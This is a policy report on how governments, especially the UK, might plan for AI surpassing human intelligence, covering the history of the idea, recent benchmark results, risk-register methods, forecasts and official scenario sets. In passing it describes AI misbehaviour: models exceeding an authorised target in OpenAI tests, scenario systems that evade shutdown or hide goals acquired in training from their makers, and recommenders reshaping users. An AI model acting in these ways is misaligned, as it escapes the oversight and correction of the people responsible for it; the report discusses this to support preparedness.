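# Planning for the loss of human intellectual primacy: frameworks, institutions and gaps

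## What it means for people to stop being the most capable intelligence

Human intellectual primacy means that no other being on Earth matches people at reasoning, planning, invention or the use of language. People have held this position throughout recorded history, and laws, labour markets, armies and elections are all organised on the assumption that it holds. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) build machines to do what people need intelligence for, and some of the field's founders thought that their work could end human primacy. Governments have to decide how to respond to this possibility before they know whether, when or in what form the change will come.

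### The basic terms

In this literature, intelligence means competence. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) called machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. A machine can meet this definition without being conscious, just as a chess program can beat a person without feeling anything.

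Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work, though definitions differ. Russell defines it strictly, as machines that "match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* uses a looser definition, AI that can learn and reason as humans do. A system with one serious weakness could meet the loose definition and fail the strict one, which is partly why well-informed people could disagree in September 2026 about whether AGI had arrived.

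Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every domain of thought. An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. None of these necessarily leads to the others. AGI could arrive and stay near the human level for a long time, and an explosion could begin before AGI if machines became good enough at AI research alone.

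### Turing, Good and the gorillas

Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, raised the prospect twice in 1951. In a lecture in Manchester, he said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." Russell read that line to the senators in 2023. Turing did not explain how machines' superior thinking would lead to their taking control.

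Turing (1951) was more careful in *Can digital computers think?*, a radio talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May. He allowed that people might keep cleverer machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

The statistician I. J. Good described how machines could overtake people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be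 the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Retellings often leave out that condition and the paper's first sentence, in which Good recommended building the machine early on the grounds that human survival depended on it.

Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. Even if his premises hold, the "explosion" could take decades if each generation of machines improved on the last by less than the one before, or had to wait for factories, electricity and slow experiments. Much also depends on the machine being "docile", which Good gave no reason to expect of one that far surpasses its makers.

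In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses gorillas to show what it is like to be the less capable species. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces the passage. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". People harm gorillas because they want land and timber, not out of malice, and whether any gorillas survive depends on human decisions in which gorillas have no say.

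The economist Edoardo Campanella pointed out in the Taipei Times in 2024 that humans would be producing their successors by design. Gorillas never had the chance to influence what humans would want, whereas engineers have traditionally given machines their objectives. But Russell warned that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may form their own objectives while learning to imitate human writing, and that nobody can find out what those objectives are. The gorilla comparison is good evidence that a less capable species can end up wholly dependent on a more capable one, but it does not show that this must happen to a species that is building the other and sees it coming.

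### Four losses

"Being overtaken by machines" covers at least four losses: rank, control, livelihood together with political leverage, and self-understanding. Gorillas lost everything at once when humans overtook them, but people might not, and a planner who treats being overtaken as a single event will prepare for the wrong thing.

People lose rank when machines think better than they do, as has already happened in chess and Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's top Go players in four games out of five. The programs remain under their owners' control, professionals still earn a living at both games, and nobody's vote counts for less. These cases show that losing rank does not by itself mean that machines take charge. But they involve only two board games, and a general loss of rank would put far more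 strain on human control, livelihoods and political power.

People can lose control of a machine that isn't clever if they cannot correct or stop it. Russell gave the example of the recommender systems that determine what billions of people read and watch on social media. Their makers train them to maximise clicks or time spent on the platform. Theoretical work and simulations suggest that the systems do this partly by gradually changing users so that their choices are easier to predict. Russell called them very simple algorithms protected by very large corporations. His evidence is incomplete because, as he complained, the companies have kept researchers from running the large experiments that would settle the matter. The public has no means of its own to correct the recommenders, but the companies could switch them off tomorrow, so this is not a full *loss of control*, in which AI systems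 act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it.

Control also need not weaken as ability grows. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond an authorised target when they faced a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its public safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model launched in September 2026, did so in 0%. Planners should not rely heavily on this result, because OpenAI was testing its own products and Live Science reported that safety concerns had since led the company to abandon the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

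Livelihood and political leverage both come from being needed. Employers pay people whose work they need, and rulers listen to people whose labour, taxes and military service they depend on. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike, demanding among other things that AI not write or rewrite literary material. A strike works only while the studios need writers. If a studio could make do with a program that cost almost nothing and did exactly as it was told, the writers would lose their pay and bargaining power even if the program wrote worse than they did. Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment when it happens slowly across a whole society. Russell expected general-purpose AI to eliminate many traditional jobs rapidly and to enfeeble society by removing much of the incentive to learn. He then told the Senate subcommittee on technology law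 that these topics were crucially important but outside the regulatory focus of its hearing. Such a subcommittee can reasonably leave them out, but the government then needs another committee to take them up.

Self-understanding is people's sense of what they are and what sets them apart. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, talked for hours with the company's language model LaMDA and came to believe it was sentient. He lost his job because of the claim, not because LaMDA replaced him. Campanella thinks LaMDA was more likely drawing on the many human stories in which a machine comes to life. If so, Lemoine changed his mind about what sets people apart because of a system that was not superior to them and that Google could switch off at will. Turing's radio talk describes the same loss on a larger scale, with the whole species humbled by its machines while still fully in control of them.

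The losses call for different remedies. Keeping rank would mean halting or holding back the technology. Keeping control requires ways to inspect machines, correct them and shut them down. Protecting livelihoods depends on income, ownership and political rights, and would still be necessary even if machines obeyed perfectly. Campanella considers autonomy more important to preserve than supremacy, which in effect means accepting the loss of rank to concentrate on control. That choice is defensible, but planners who make it need to say so openly.

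### Where things stand in late 2026

The result that drew the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation uses to measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model with two harnesses, the software that supplies a model with information and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the Standard harness,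 so Astra's gain over Sol on the same harness was about 55 percentage points.

Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a mathematics problem set maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026), Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the strongest models from one another. The evidence on Good's feedback loop is less dramatic. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has found no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. A lasting doubling would be an early sign of an intelligence explosion. Its absence at one company is weak evidence about next year, but it is a reason to distinguish machines that excel at hard problems from machines that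 greatly speed up the making of their successors. Headlines tend to conflate the two.

### Why no single test can settle it

A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar point about Sol in July. The neutral Standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but a planner who wants to know what a system can do in the world should look at the best harness available, because users will look for it too.

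High scores also fail to carry over to other situations. Russell's research group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, and found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. Newer models have gaps too. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* describes a comparison run by Partly, a company that sells AI for car repair. The best general-purpose model identified the exact variant of a vehicle 20% of the time, while human experts were right on their first pick for about 93% of 250 cars. Partly has an interest in that result. Its own specialised system was right 95% of the time, so machines can do the task, but the general-purpose models could not do it reliably. That matters for the claim about AGI because the claim is about generality.

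There is also no agreed threshold for AGI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced after the launch that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people might one day date its creation to about this time. The management scholar Ethan Mollick prefers the term "jagged AGI", for systems that are superhuman in some domains and unreliable in others. Live Science reports that ARC Prize denied that saturating its own benchmark proves AGI, because closed and deterministic puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world.

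Campanella recounts the sceptical case that the entrepreneur Erik Larson made in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, that human thought depends on abduction, the leap to a plausible explanation, which no set of rules or statistical model can capture. Yet on ARC-AGI-3 Astra turned unfamiliar environments into compact logical accounts of how they worked, which looks a good deal like abduction, if only inside a puzzle. A deeper problem is that general capability can't be ranked on a single scale. A machine could be far better than people at breaking into computers or at persuasion and still be unable to tell one car from another. Planners would do better to ask which abilities bear on each loss and track those.

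### What a planning framework has to do

Campanella reports Russell's view that we should prepare for AI as NASA prepares for asteroids, by working on defences even though no collision is imminent. The parallel is imperfect because astronomers can compute an asteroid's orbit, while AI experts disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. That uncertainty strengthens the case for starting early. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the policy institute RAND, concludes that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before the crisis begins. It also looks for "no regret" investments, which would benefit a society even if the feared risk never materialised.

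A planning framework is an ordered set of methods for deciding in advance who will do what about a future that nobody can predict. It differs from a plan as a recipe differs from a meal, and one framework can yield different plans for different countries. For the loss of intellectual primacy it has to perform these tasks:

1. Get the possibility into official plans, beginning with the risk register, a government's ranked list of threats.
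2. Write scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures for testing plans, even though forecasts disagree.
3. Choose an aim: which of the four losses to prevent, which to soften and which to accept.
4. Work out what the government must be able to do, such as order a data centre to stop a workload.
5. Fix triggers, the observable conditions that will start a specified action.
6. Prepare an emergency response and rehearse it.
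7. Identify the questions that people must settle before machines are ahead.
8. Limit the authority that more capable machines may hold.
9. Give each of these duties to an institution with the powers and the staff to carry it out.

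## Getting the possibility into official plans

Governments keep lists of the dangers they consider worth preparing for. The UK's list is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a restricted document, and the Cabinet Office publishes a shorter version as the National Risk Register. Each danger on the list has a department responsible for it and a scenario to plan against, while work on other dangers depends on individual officials finding time for it. The UK is a good test case because much of its method is public, including its rules for excluding dangers.

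### How a danger gets onto the list

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, describes how UK government departments assess risks. Each department looks for dangers in its own policy area and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each one, which falls between the most likely outcome and the worst conceivable one. Experts challenge the scenario, the department scores it for likelihood and impact, and ministers approve the result. One department then leads planning for the risk. The 2019 assessment covered about 130 risks and scored likelihood on a five-point scale, with each extra point representing a tenfold increase.

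A methodology paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives the criteria for including a risk. The risk had to be a credible possibility within two years. For most risks, this meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year. For attacks, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability and that the country was vulnerable. They set aside risks that did not meet these criteria, risks whose effects resembled those of a more likely one, and risks they had too little evidence to assess.

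The minimum probability is low enough to include an event that would happen about once in 100,000 years. The paper converts 1 in 100,000 into 0.00001%, which is really 1 in 10 million, so the officials involved may not have had much feel for how small the probability is.

### Where advanced AI drops out

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that the two-year horizon and the floor exclude the kind of novel, uncertain risk that advanced AI poses. Their description of the horizon is out of date. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments now assess non-malicious risks over five years and only malicious ones over two. They would presumably assess an AI system's unintended escape from control over five years, but a criminal's use of the same system over two.

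The longer horizon was one of the Lords committee's main demands. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, defended it, arguing that officials can say more about a risk over a short period than over a long one. This was a reasonable argument, but researchers at the Alan Turing Institute warned that some risks, especially technological ones, move from unlikely to likely very fast. They called this speed the "velocity" of a risk. The committee recommended a five-year horizon, reassessed yearly, plus a 15-year assessment for chronic, low-likelihood and hard-to-time risks.

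The UK government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted the "spirit" of the report. In January 2023 a minister told the Lords that the main focus was on the next five years, according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). Hansard also records that a committee member, who had joined hoping to tackle extreme risks from technologies such as AI, was disappointed to find that official thinking rarely went beyond two years.

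How officials classify AI now matters more than how far ahead they look. The UK government (2025) describes the NSRA as its authoritative statement of the most serious *acute* risks, which are sudden events that call for an emergency response. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) puts AI among the *chronic* risks, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. These gradually erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. Officials analyse chronic risks separately, and the owners of acute risks must then show how the chronic ones make theirs worse. AI therefore enters the main list as an aggravating factor, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The 2026 register has 95 entries, including new ones for digital failures and disruption to data infrastructure. The guide does not include an AI system acting outside human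 control among the dangers it singles out as most significant.

The label "chronic" suits some of what people stand to lose. They could lose their livelihoods and political leverage over decades, and an annual emergency exercise would do little about that. But loss of control could unfold in days, and when officials give all of AI one label, they treat this possible emergency as another slow trend. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this leaves the UK with only one current route to planning for an acute AI crisis, which is a separate assessment of the government's response capabilities.

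The rule about insufficient evidence is harder to get around. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate its likelihood, and nobody can demonstrate the intent and capability of a system that does not exist yet. The Lords committee responded by borrowing a scheme from the German risk scholar Ortwin Renn, who sorts risks partly by what people don't know about them. Advanced AI fits well in his "Pythia" class, named after the oracle at Delphi, which covers dangers whose likelihood and extent are both highly uncertain. Under a scheme like Renn's, officials consider this uncertainty when deciding how to manage a risk, rather than leaving the risk off the list because of it, as could happen under the older British rules.

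### The plan for the wrong pandemic

Including a risk in an official register helps less if the register describes the wrong scenario. The UK had ranked pandemic influenza as a top-priority risk since 2010, and in 2019 an international index placed the country second in the world for health security. The 2017 public register described an influenza pandemic that could make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. A separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses, described an outbreak with several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19.

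Hargreaves told the Lords committee that there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be influenza. As Mengesha and colleagues note, the preparations did not anticipate transmission by people without symptoms, which accounted for much of the spread of COVID-19. Officials had built the main plan around influenza even though a 2016 exercise on an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, had left them with questions about quarantine and protective equipment that would have been useful in 2020.

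Planning for AI could easily repeat the mistake of the influenza plan by covering only one scenario. If the register's only AI scenario were a model escaping from a data centre, departments would be unprepared for an automated financial system that nobody dared switch off. Vallance and two former chief scientific advisers each told the committee that officials should consider several scenarios for a single risk.

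The 2026 register offers a more encouraging precedent. It includes "disease X", a pandemic from an unidentified pathogen, with a likelihood of 5–25% over five years and a catastrophic impact. British officials had centuries of pandemics to draw on for this assessment and have no such record for AI. But they have accepted that a plan can start from an event's effects on the country without specifying its exact source.

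### The message from the aliens

In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation has announced that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thinks "pandemonium" would be too weak a word for the reaction, and he finds the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI underwhelming by comparison. In his view, a twenty-year uncertainty about the date does not excuse a failure to prepare for AI, just as it would not for the aliens.

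The comparison assumes a good deal. The aliens' message settles that they are coming, and with AI that is exactly what people dispute.

Humanity might not prepare for the aliens either. Researchers at the International Academy of Astronautics drew up a protocol for such a message in 1989 and revised it in 2010 as the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. A task group began work on a further revision in 2022. Under the 2010 text, a scientist who thinks she has found a signal should check it with other investigators before announcing it. If it holds up, she should inform the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations, make the data available, and help to protect the radio frequencies on which it arrived. Nobody should reply without first seeking the guidance and consent of a broadly representative international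 body. The principles are voluntary and mainly cover how to announce a discovery. They contain nothing about defence, the economy or who would hold authority after contact.

Protocols for responding to a signal from extraterrestrial intelligence transfer poorly to AI. A radio signal either comes from another intelligence or does not, and astronomers can check it with their own telescopes. AI has no agreed threshold to cross, and outsiders can examine a model only as far as its developer lets them. A company that announces AGI also has a commercial interest in how customers and investors react, while an astronomer who announces a detection may gain fame but has no product to sell. Distance gives astronomers time, since a reply to even a nearby star would take years to arrive. With AI, the equivalent of replying is using the system, and millions of people might have been doing so for months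 before anyone convened an international body.

The dispute over Astra's puzzle scores suggests that the rule about checking first could still be useful. A government could require a developer that believes it has crossed a major threshold to notify a named official and let independent evaluators repeat the tests before it makes the claim publicly.

### Planning for what may never happen

Defence planners offer a more practical model than astronomers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that officials should treat AGI as they treat a war over Taiwan or an attack like the one on 11 September 2001. Planners prepare for such events even though they disagree about how likely they are. They ask whether a scenario is plausible, whether it would matter, and whether responding would require preparation. Language models did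 the primary drafting of this RAND report under human direction, which is a reason to judge the argument on its merits and give the report's authority little weight.

Jim Mitre, who helped set up the Pentagon's AI office, reasons the same way. When RAND asked him in 2025 how AI would develop over the next five years, he said he didn't know. He thought AGI was plausible and its consequences would be very large, which was reason enough to think it through.

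The weak part of this argument is its claim that AGI is plausible. An alien invasion would also matter and take preparation, but defence ministries don't plan for one because they don't find it plausible. Planners can judge the threat to Taiwan by counting ships and reading speeches, and terrorists had already hijacked aircraft before 2001. The case for AGI's plausibility depends on contested interpretations of technical trends, and critics focus on those interpretations.

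### The science-fiction objection

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes the critics' case at length. He also uses the Taiwan comparison, but draws a different lesson from it. Policymakers often have to judge things that nobody can prove, such as whether China will invade. He argues that they are much worse equipped to make such judgments about AI, and must make them in a media and investment climate that rewards hype.

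He then examines each assumption. AI had improved because developers used more data and computing power, but many earlier trends in machine learning had fizzled out, and both data and computing were becoming expensive. The systems made up facts and coped badly with unfamiliar events, and many computer scientists thought that fixing this would take breakthroughs that might never come. Excelling at some tasks did not imply general intelligence. Generative AI's creative work had stunned experts, for example, but huge investments in self-driving cars had yet to pay off. O'Shaughnessy prefers to see AI as the latest stage in the spread of mathematics and data through modern life, with people still directing its effects.

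He foresees three kinds of damage if governments think otherwise. Attention and money would go to hypothetical systems at the expense of existing ones. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies that covered only models more powerful than any then available, which largely exempted the products the companies were already selling. Fear of superintelligence could also justify expensive policies, such as harsher restrictions on China or a licence for training an advanced model, which small firms would struggle to obtain. The same fear would move decisions into security forums such as the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say.

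O'Shaughnessy ends by asking for evidence that superintelligence is "more than just science fiction". *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, offers the atomic bomb as a reply. H. G. Wells put such a weapon in a novel in 1914. He wrongly imagined bombs that burned for days, but President Roosevelt would have made a serious mistake if he had dismissed the physicists' warning of 1939 because it sounded like Wells. The example shows only that fiction is no evidence either way, since novelists have also imagined plenty of machines that nobody ever built. The more useful part of the story is Roosevelt's first step, which was to set up an advisory committee that cost little and committed him to almost nothing.

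Parts of O'Shaughnessy's technical case have held up poorly since 2023. The improvement did not stall, and Astra's puzzle results count against him on coping with unfamiliar situations, one of the abilities he found lacking. His warning about generality has held up better, given the general-purpose models that could not reliably identify a car. The licences he feared have not been the main policy result. California has imposed reporting duties on large developers since January 2026, and New York's begin in January 2027. The reverse of his prediction has happened in the UK register, where present-day worries about cyber attacks and IT failures have crowded out superintelligence.

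The drawbacks he describes also come from drastic measures, and a register entry is a much smaller commitment than a licensing regime. An entry still takes up officials' time, and the Lords committee already thought the NSRA too long to be useful, so each addition needs to be justified. O'Shaughnessy's worry about excluded voices applies fairly strongly here, because a restricted security document is the kind of forum he had in mind. The committee wanted the government to publish the assessment wherever national security allowed and to involve business and voluntary groups in writing it, and an AI entry would need that openness more than most entries.

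### Putting a number on it

Expert forecasts differ widely, but they have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that a large survey of AI researchers in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, and some company leaders expected AGI within one to four years. These estimates are fragile because rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, and the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's record against.

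The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

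To compare that figure with the register's floor, a planner has to turn it into a yearly risk. If the chance *p* of AGI arriving is the same in each of the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, the chance of no AGI arriving in that period is (1 − *p*)²⁴. Setting this equal to 0.6 gives a *p* of about 2.1%. If only one arrival in a hundred caused a national catastrophe, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would be about 0.021%, or 2 in 10,000, which is about 20 times the floor.

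The 1% is an assumption for the sake of the example and comes from no survey. Other inputs give other answers:

| Chance of AGI | Share of arrivals that cause a catastrophe | Yearly risk | Multiple of the floor | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% by 2050 | 1% | 0.021% | 21 | 0.10% |
| 40% by 2050 | 10% | 0.21% | 210 | 1.0% |
| 40% by 2050 | 0.1% | 0.0021% | 2 | 0.01% |
| 50% by 2047 | 1% | 0.032% | 32 | 0.15% |
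| 50% by 2035 | 1% | 0.074% | 74 | 0.32% |
| 10% by 2050 | 0.1% | 0.0004% | 0.4 | 0.002% |

Only the last row, which combines a sceptical forecast with a very benign view of the outcome, falls below the floor. On the panel's forecast, the risk would reach the floor if the arrival of AGI had about a 1 in 2,100 chance of leading to catastrophe. Someone who accepted a 1% chance would need to put the probability of AGI by 2050 below about 2.4% to keep the risk off the list.

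The calculation is heavily simplified. It assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI arriving, which probably overstates the risk in the next year or two for anyone who expects AGI around mid-century. Even if the chance for next year were 0.2%, the risk would be twice the floor. Multiplying one median by another does not give a true median for the panel. The calculation also assumes that catastrophe follows in the year AGI arrives, and it ignores harm from systems that fall short of AGI. Above all, the old rule required *evidence* of a 1 in 100,000 chance, and an official could reasonably doubt that an opinion survey qualifies.

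Meeting the minimum threshold for inclusion would not put AI near the top of the register. The lowest likelihood band in the 2026 edition covers anything under 0.2% over the assessment period, and the base case, at 0.10% over five years, falls within it. This low likelihood need not count against AI, since the guide calls a national power outage a low-likelihood, catastrophic risk and still lists it among the most significant the country faces.

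### Writing the entry

Under the procedure described in the Covid-19 Inquiry's paper, a department that wanted to add a risk wrote a rationale with references, and a cross-government group examined it. The group asked whether the scenario had consequences that no existing entry captured, and whether it was much more likely than others with similar effects. A proposal to add an AI risk could fail at this stage, because a power cut affects a hospital in the same way whether a hostile state or a runaway AI system caused it. The proposal therefore has to explain how the AI case differs. An AI system might adapt to each countermeasure, have no government behind it to negotiate with, and be running inside the tools that responders rely on.

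Planners would do better to propose two entries than one, with an acute entry covering loss of control and a chronic entry covering gradual disempowerment. The acute entry would include several scenarios, to avoid repeating the mistake made with influenza. The same paper told officials to describe a chronic risk as an increase over a stated period, which suits gradual disempowerment well. For example, the share of benefit decisions that no official can check might rise from a tenth to a half over ten years.

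British planners can press for this in late 2026. According to the Hazards Forum (2026), a new Lords committee on national resilience is due to report by 30 November, and its remit includes how risks connect across sectors, countries and timeframes. The committee could ask which department would have to propose an entry on loss of control, and whether any department has tried.

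## Writing scenarios when forecasts disagree

An entry on loss of control would need several scenarios. Scenario planning suits deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Officials can write down several futures and work out how their plans would fare in each, without waiting for forecasters to agree on whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

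### How planners build a set

The Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK government's current set of scenarios, in June 2026. The office wants all departments to use the set as a shared baseline for long-term planning.

Planners first choose the critical uncertainties, the factors that matter most and could plausibly go either way. The office has six: how capable AI becomes, who can access it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how far it displaces workers, and how well countries cooperate. Security covers both criminal use of AI and whether it stays under human control.

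To combine the uncertainties, planners describe a plausible extreme for 2030 at each end of each scale. When the office first did this in 2023, it had five uncertainties, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. (With today's six uncertainties, the team might remove a combination in which a technology that hardly any firm uses causes mass layoffs.) Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The vote removed eight coherent scenarios, so anyone judging such a set should also ask to see the rejected scenarios.

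Planners then write a narrative for each surviving combination, test policies against it, and revise the set as the world changes. The British narratives leave out anything the UK government might do, so a department can add its own policy and see what difference it makes. The office does not estimate how likely each future is.

### Five British futures

The office sorts its scenarios by three technological trajectories. If progress slows, machines outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. They write nearly all computer code, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. In the Slow Burn scenario, firms tightly control AI and few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, which helps both small businesses and criminals. Rogue systems occasionally gather resources and evade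 shutdown, even though they are among the least capable AI systems in the office's scenarios.

In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, progress continues until machines match the average person at most cognitive tasks and can finish projects that would take an experienced worker a month. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most decisions, new jobs appear and unemployment holds steady. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, firms replace staff on a large scale, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs.

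In Take-Off, progress accelerates, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most advanced system picked up goals during training that it conceals from its makers while running critical infrastructure. People still sign off on major decisions, but they mostly approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

The office scores each narrative from 1 to 5:

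| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative, so a 1 for capability still means systems much better than those of 2026. They are also too rough for arithmetic, since an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access and the narrative gives it a 3. The most useful comparison in the table is between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, because machines are equally capable in both but the loss of livelihood is very different.

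The office defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. Three of its five scenarios meet that definition. Only Take-Off has machines surpassing experts in all areas, and it stops just short of superintelligence because the machines' large advantages are confined to certain domains.

### What departments do with them

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In stress testing, a team tests its policy against all five scenarios, notes where it fails, and looks for changes that would help in more than one. In backcasting, the team decides what it wants 2030 to look like and works backwards to the steps needed today. The third exercise adds a shock, such as the discovery that safety checks agreed with the leading laboratories don't work because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system for every use.

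The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the framework. It took advanced AI as given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each scenario further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were credible. Dropping the slow scenarios kept officials from planning for the easy case, but they also did not test the health service against Slow Burn's 2028 market correction, in which many start-ups collapse.

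The department also reinterpreted the uncertainties, redefining security as the question of whether governance can manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". That is a reasonable concern for a health ministry, but it leaves out the central danger of Take-Off, a system that hides its goals and resists control. Any department that tailors the scenarios to its own work could omit that danger for similarly sensible reasons.

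### What changed from the earlier set

Officials wrote the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 but published it only in April 2025, when its description of the technology was about two years out of date. The 2026 team kept most of the themes but rewrote the evidence and narratives. It also separated job displacement from AI adoption, since firms can use AI heavily without cutting jobs.

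"AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the office no longer thinks AI is likely to disappoint conclusively. "Wild West" scored 3 for capability, the middle of the range, but its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1 and represents a slowdown. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 4 out of 5 for safety, although one of its systems might have become too general for anyone to evaluate. Take-Off scores 1 for safety, and its system explicitly has goals of its own.

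The 2026 team added Augmented Growth, a largely favourable scenario, to give a more balanced picture. The earlier team had deliberately left out any such scenario because most of the experts it consulted thought that governments would have to act to secure the benefits of AI and limit the risks.

### Three other sets

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), focuses on what AI will be able to do. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The authors score each scenario on nine abilities, from language to robotics, with 5 as roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on the seven cognitive abilities and 4 on the two physical ones. They include superintelligence only as a variant, which they label speculative.

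The lowest scenario in the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues soon looked too low. In it, progress stalls, and the systems of 2030 can complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person four hours. The Government Office for Science cites a figure of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the paper appeared. The comparison is rough, and the paper used information only up to October 2025. Progress could still stall, but planners testing that case should start it from a higher level.

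*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), builds five scenarios by varying whether automated research makes AI progress fast and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. Each scenario splits into two endings. In Plateau, the split comes when the leading company risks everything on a huge training run. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and the slower pace of change gives most people time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm shops and local governments. The two endings show planners how much can depend on one event that no government controls.

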